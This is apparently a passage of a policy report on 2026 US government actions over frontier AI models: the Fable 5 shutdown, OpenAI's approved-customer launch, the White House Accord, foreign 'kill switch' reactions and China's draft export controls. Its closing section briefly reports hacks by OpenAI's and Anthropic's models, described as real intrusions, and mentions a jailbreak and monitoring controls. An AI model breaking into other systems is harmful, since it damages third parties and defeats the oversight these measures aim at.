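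Another Republican, Bill Huizenga, complained that BIS was doing too little. Four committee chairmen had asked it in October 2025 to act on chipmaking equipment and undersea cables, and it had not done so. It had also added no one to its export blacklist since that month, the longest gap since 2008. BIS shut down Fable 5 in an evening but was otherwise unusually inactive, which suggests that the June order came more from alarm about one product than from a general campaign.

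Kessler also said he expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models. For now, he pointed to the executive order of 2 June, which asks developers to voluntarily submit models for review.

### OpenAI's approved customers

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of models led by one called Sol. The government had asked it to limit the initial release to a small group of partners, of whom there were about 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

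Accounts differ on who chose the partners. Sam Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relied on reporting by The Information. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, mentions only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Altman's post on X is consistent with what he reportedly told staff. He wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he did not like "the government picking the customers", as quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

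No law required OpenAI to agree to a phased release. The idea came out of its talks with the White House cybersecurity and science policy offices. After OpenAI shared its plans with senior officials, Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to proceed until more agencies had signed off. The call came twelve days after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, so Altman knew what might follow a refusal.

OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step toward a wider release within weeks, but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It wanted to agree with the administration on a repeatable procedure instead.

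The June order can't explain why OpenAI consulted the government about releasing GPT-5.6, but it may explain why the terms became so strict. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic switched off its models, a source told Axios for *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It had also been showing them the model for about a month. OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer or that only about 20 would get access at first. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, call the order the most significant American intervention in an AI company's operations up to then, and say its effects reached OpenAI in particular. However, officials' general fear of models with hacking abilities could have had the same effect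 on the terms.

OpenAI's case was also much milder than a withdrawal, since nobody lost a service they were using and OpenAI's older models stayed on sale. Both cases involved an approved list. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its partners, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American organisations. The government was then deciding, organisation by organisation, who could use the newest models of two leading American laboratories.

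Press accounts of the GPT-5.6 launch, Kessler's hearing and the White House's later dealings with the companies mention no second shutdown order. "Is informed" letters are private, but customers would notice within minutes if one took a popular model offline. A letter that delayed a launch or cut off a handful of foreign companies could stay secret for a long time.

### Promises, Gold Eagle and the Accord

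Anthropic's promise about future models reaches furthest of those it made to get the controls lifted. Lutnick's letter of 12 June concerned only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but his letter of 30 June, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, has the company working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for later models too. Anthropic also offered to show officials its reports on attackers before publishing them and to join a government clearinghouse for software flaws. Any power officials have to withdraw a model comes from the export laws, not from these promises, and Lutnick reserved the right to use it again if Anthropic broke its word.

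The clearinghouse appears to be the one the White House calls Gold Eagle. It collects reports of software flaws so that the software's maintainers can fix them. It does not decide which models a company may release and cannot take one out of service. On 14 August the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, scaled it back to a service that sorts reports and removes duplicates before passing them to an existing platform, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

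More importantly for releases, the 2 June order gave agencies until 1 August to settle a benchmark for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The White House said they finished on time but did not disclose the benchmark or its reviewers, so outsiders can't check whether officials apply the same standard to every company. A bill from Senator Mark Warner, S. 5061, would replace the voluntary scheme with a compulsory review by the NSA.

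On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company undertook to:

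- run technical controls that watch for dangerous abilities, and for models that break into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work;
- have an outside auditor or evaluator check them too;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of all this.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards and best practices.

The Accord contains no power to withdraw a model. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Its text allows for turning the measures into law later. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, which could decide to take a model down, but the commitment does not require the committee to tell the government what the auditors found. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method, so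 different companies' audits may be hard to compare.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies run clouds that removed Fable 5 in June. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not explain what it could do.

The Accord might still make a repeat of the June order less likely if a company were willing to share its auditor's work with officials on the day they threatened to shut down its model.

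### "Kill switch" talk abroad

Foreign governments and customers saw Washington end access for everyone in an evening. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the episode proved that the United States holds "a real 'kill-switch'" over essential technologies and is willing to use it. Aura Salla, from the Parliament's largest group, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can turn off overnight. Asian technology executives used the disruption to advertise their own products.

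On 16 July Secretary of State Marco Rubio cabled American diplomats talking points to counter talk of an AI "kill switch", The Straits Times reported in *Marco Rubio on AI tech 'kill switch' talk*. The cable did not mention Anthropic or the June order. Rubio told diplomats to argue that "pausing narrow uses" of a powerful new technology, or testing it for 30 days before release, is not a kill switch, and that the government has no "magic button".

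The last point is true, since Anthropic's staff and its cloud partners switched the models off. But "narrow uses" poorly describes an order that covered every use of the models by foreigners anywhere in the world. The cable also recommends American companies as builders of AI infrastructure abroad, with the slogan "They build it. It's yours." In June, Amazon removed Fable 5 from its data centres outside the United States as well, so a country can own the building and the chips and still depend on a model whose weights belong to a company in San Francisco.

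Edward Fishman, of the Council on Foreign Relations, sympathised with the safety reasons for the order but thought the sales pitch would be difficult to make. He said the administration had used tariffs and sanctions against friends as well as rivals, and that Europeans feared it would one day use their dependence on American AI the same way. Salla mentioned American threats against Denmark.

Europe was pushing for its own AI before the June order. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres, and earlier in 2026 Rubio had told diplomats to oppose foreign laws that keep data at home. The order gave supporters of European AI an easily understood example. Building a European rival to Fable 5 would still take years and a lot of money, so for now the order has mostly given European customers a reason to keep a second supplier.

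### China's draft

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Companies would need a licence to transfer abroad the weights, source code or other core technology of the most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three thresholds, and a model need meet only one: at least 10²⁶ operations in training, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) gives a further condition, that the model was trained by its developer on "important data", which China's regulator defines as information whose leak may endanger national security or economic and social stability.

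No Chinese model would meet the computing threshold yet, since the largest Chinese training runs use about a fifth of that amount. Four Chinese models had passed the size threshold by late October, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The top-ten test is the loosest because the draft does not specify whose ranking counts.

The Chinese ministries made roughly the distinction between using a model remotely and exporting it that Lutnick had ignored. Letting foreigners use a model through an app, a website or an API would need no licence, as RTTNews' *China Proposes Export Controls On 23 AI Technologies Amid U.S. Tech Rivalry* (2026) notes, but installing a covered model on servers overseas would count as an export. Someone in Portugal could keep using Kimi K3 in a browser, whereas the reading of American law behind the June letter treated that person's use of Fable 5 as an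 export from the first question. China also published a draft and took comments until 15 November, while Anthropic got a private letter.

The draft would not let Beijing recall much. It exempts technology that is already public, so it would not cover weights that people have downloaded, and it offers simplified licences for open-source exports. ChinaTalk points out that this gives laboratories a reason to publish their largest models before the rule becomes final. Under one part already in force, companies have had to register transfers of the listed technologies before making them since 16 October, including transfers already under way. Registration creates a record of who holds which technology, which a government would need to stop a deployment later.

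There is little sign that Beijing was copying Washington's June order. China updates this list regularly and added algorithms to it in 2020, when Trump was threatening to ban TikTok. The new draft would also cover deals like Meta's purchase of the Chinese-founded agent company Manus, a deal Chinese authorities made the parties reverse. The only thing the ministries may have borrowed from the United States is the figure of 10²⁶, which President Biden's 2023 executive order used and the Trump administration has since abandoned.

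### A quarrel with one company?

Some evidence suggests that the June order was a one-off, caused by hostility between Anthropic and the administration. The company had been fighting the Pentagon since February, and The Decoder calls that tension one likely factor in the shutdown. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the reported flaw and said it had damaged the government's trust. The official was objecting to Anthropic's behavior as much as to Fable 5's capabilities. When the models returned, Bove described the result as a "fragile truce". If this explanation is right, a company on better terms with the White House is unlikely to face a similar order, and a new administration or a settlement with the Pentagon might end the matter.

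But the quarrel can't explain OpenAI's treatment, because OpenAI had cooperated for weeks and still had to hold back GPT-5.6. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, recorded shortly after the order, took it as a sign that an administration which had mocked its predecessor for overregulating AI had "caught the AI safety bug". Hürriyet Daily News' *US gov't lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* reports that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, likened the abilities of frontier models to "digital nuclear" weapons in a speech on 30 June. Officials who think that way have a reason to control any company's models.

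The two explanations can both be true if fear of hacking motivated the officials and the quarrel affected their method. OpenAI got phone calls and a request, while Anthropic got 90 minutes and then a letter threatening prosecution. Even that difference has an innocent explanation. OpenAI had not yet released its model, so officials could ask it to wait without taking anything from anyone.

The hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which the companies disclosed in July, are a better test. These were real intrusions, whereas Amazon's researchers had only shown what Fable 5 might help someone do. The American responses that became public were the bill to create a kill switch and then the Accord, which both companies signed. If officials had simply wanted to punish Anthropic, Claude's attacks gave them a much better excuse than the jailbreak had. Both companies should also have received a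 similar letter if officials had adopted the June letter as their standard response to a dangerous model.
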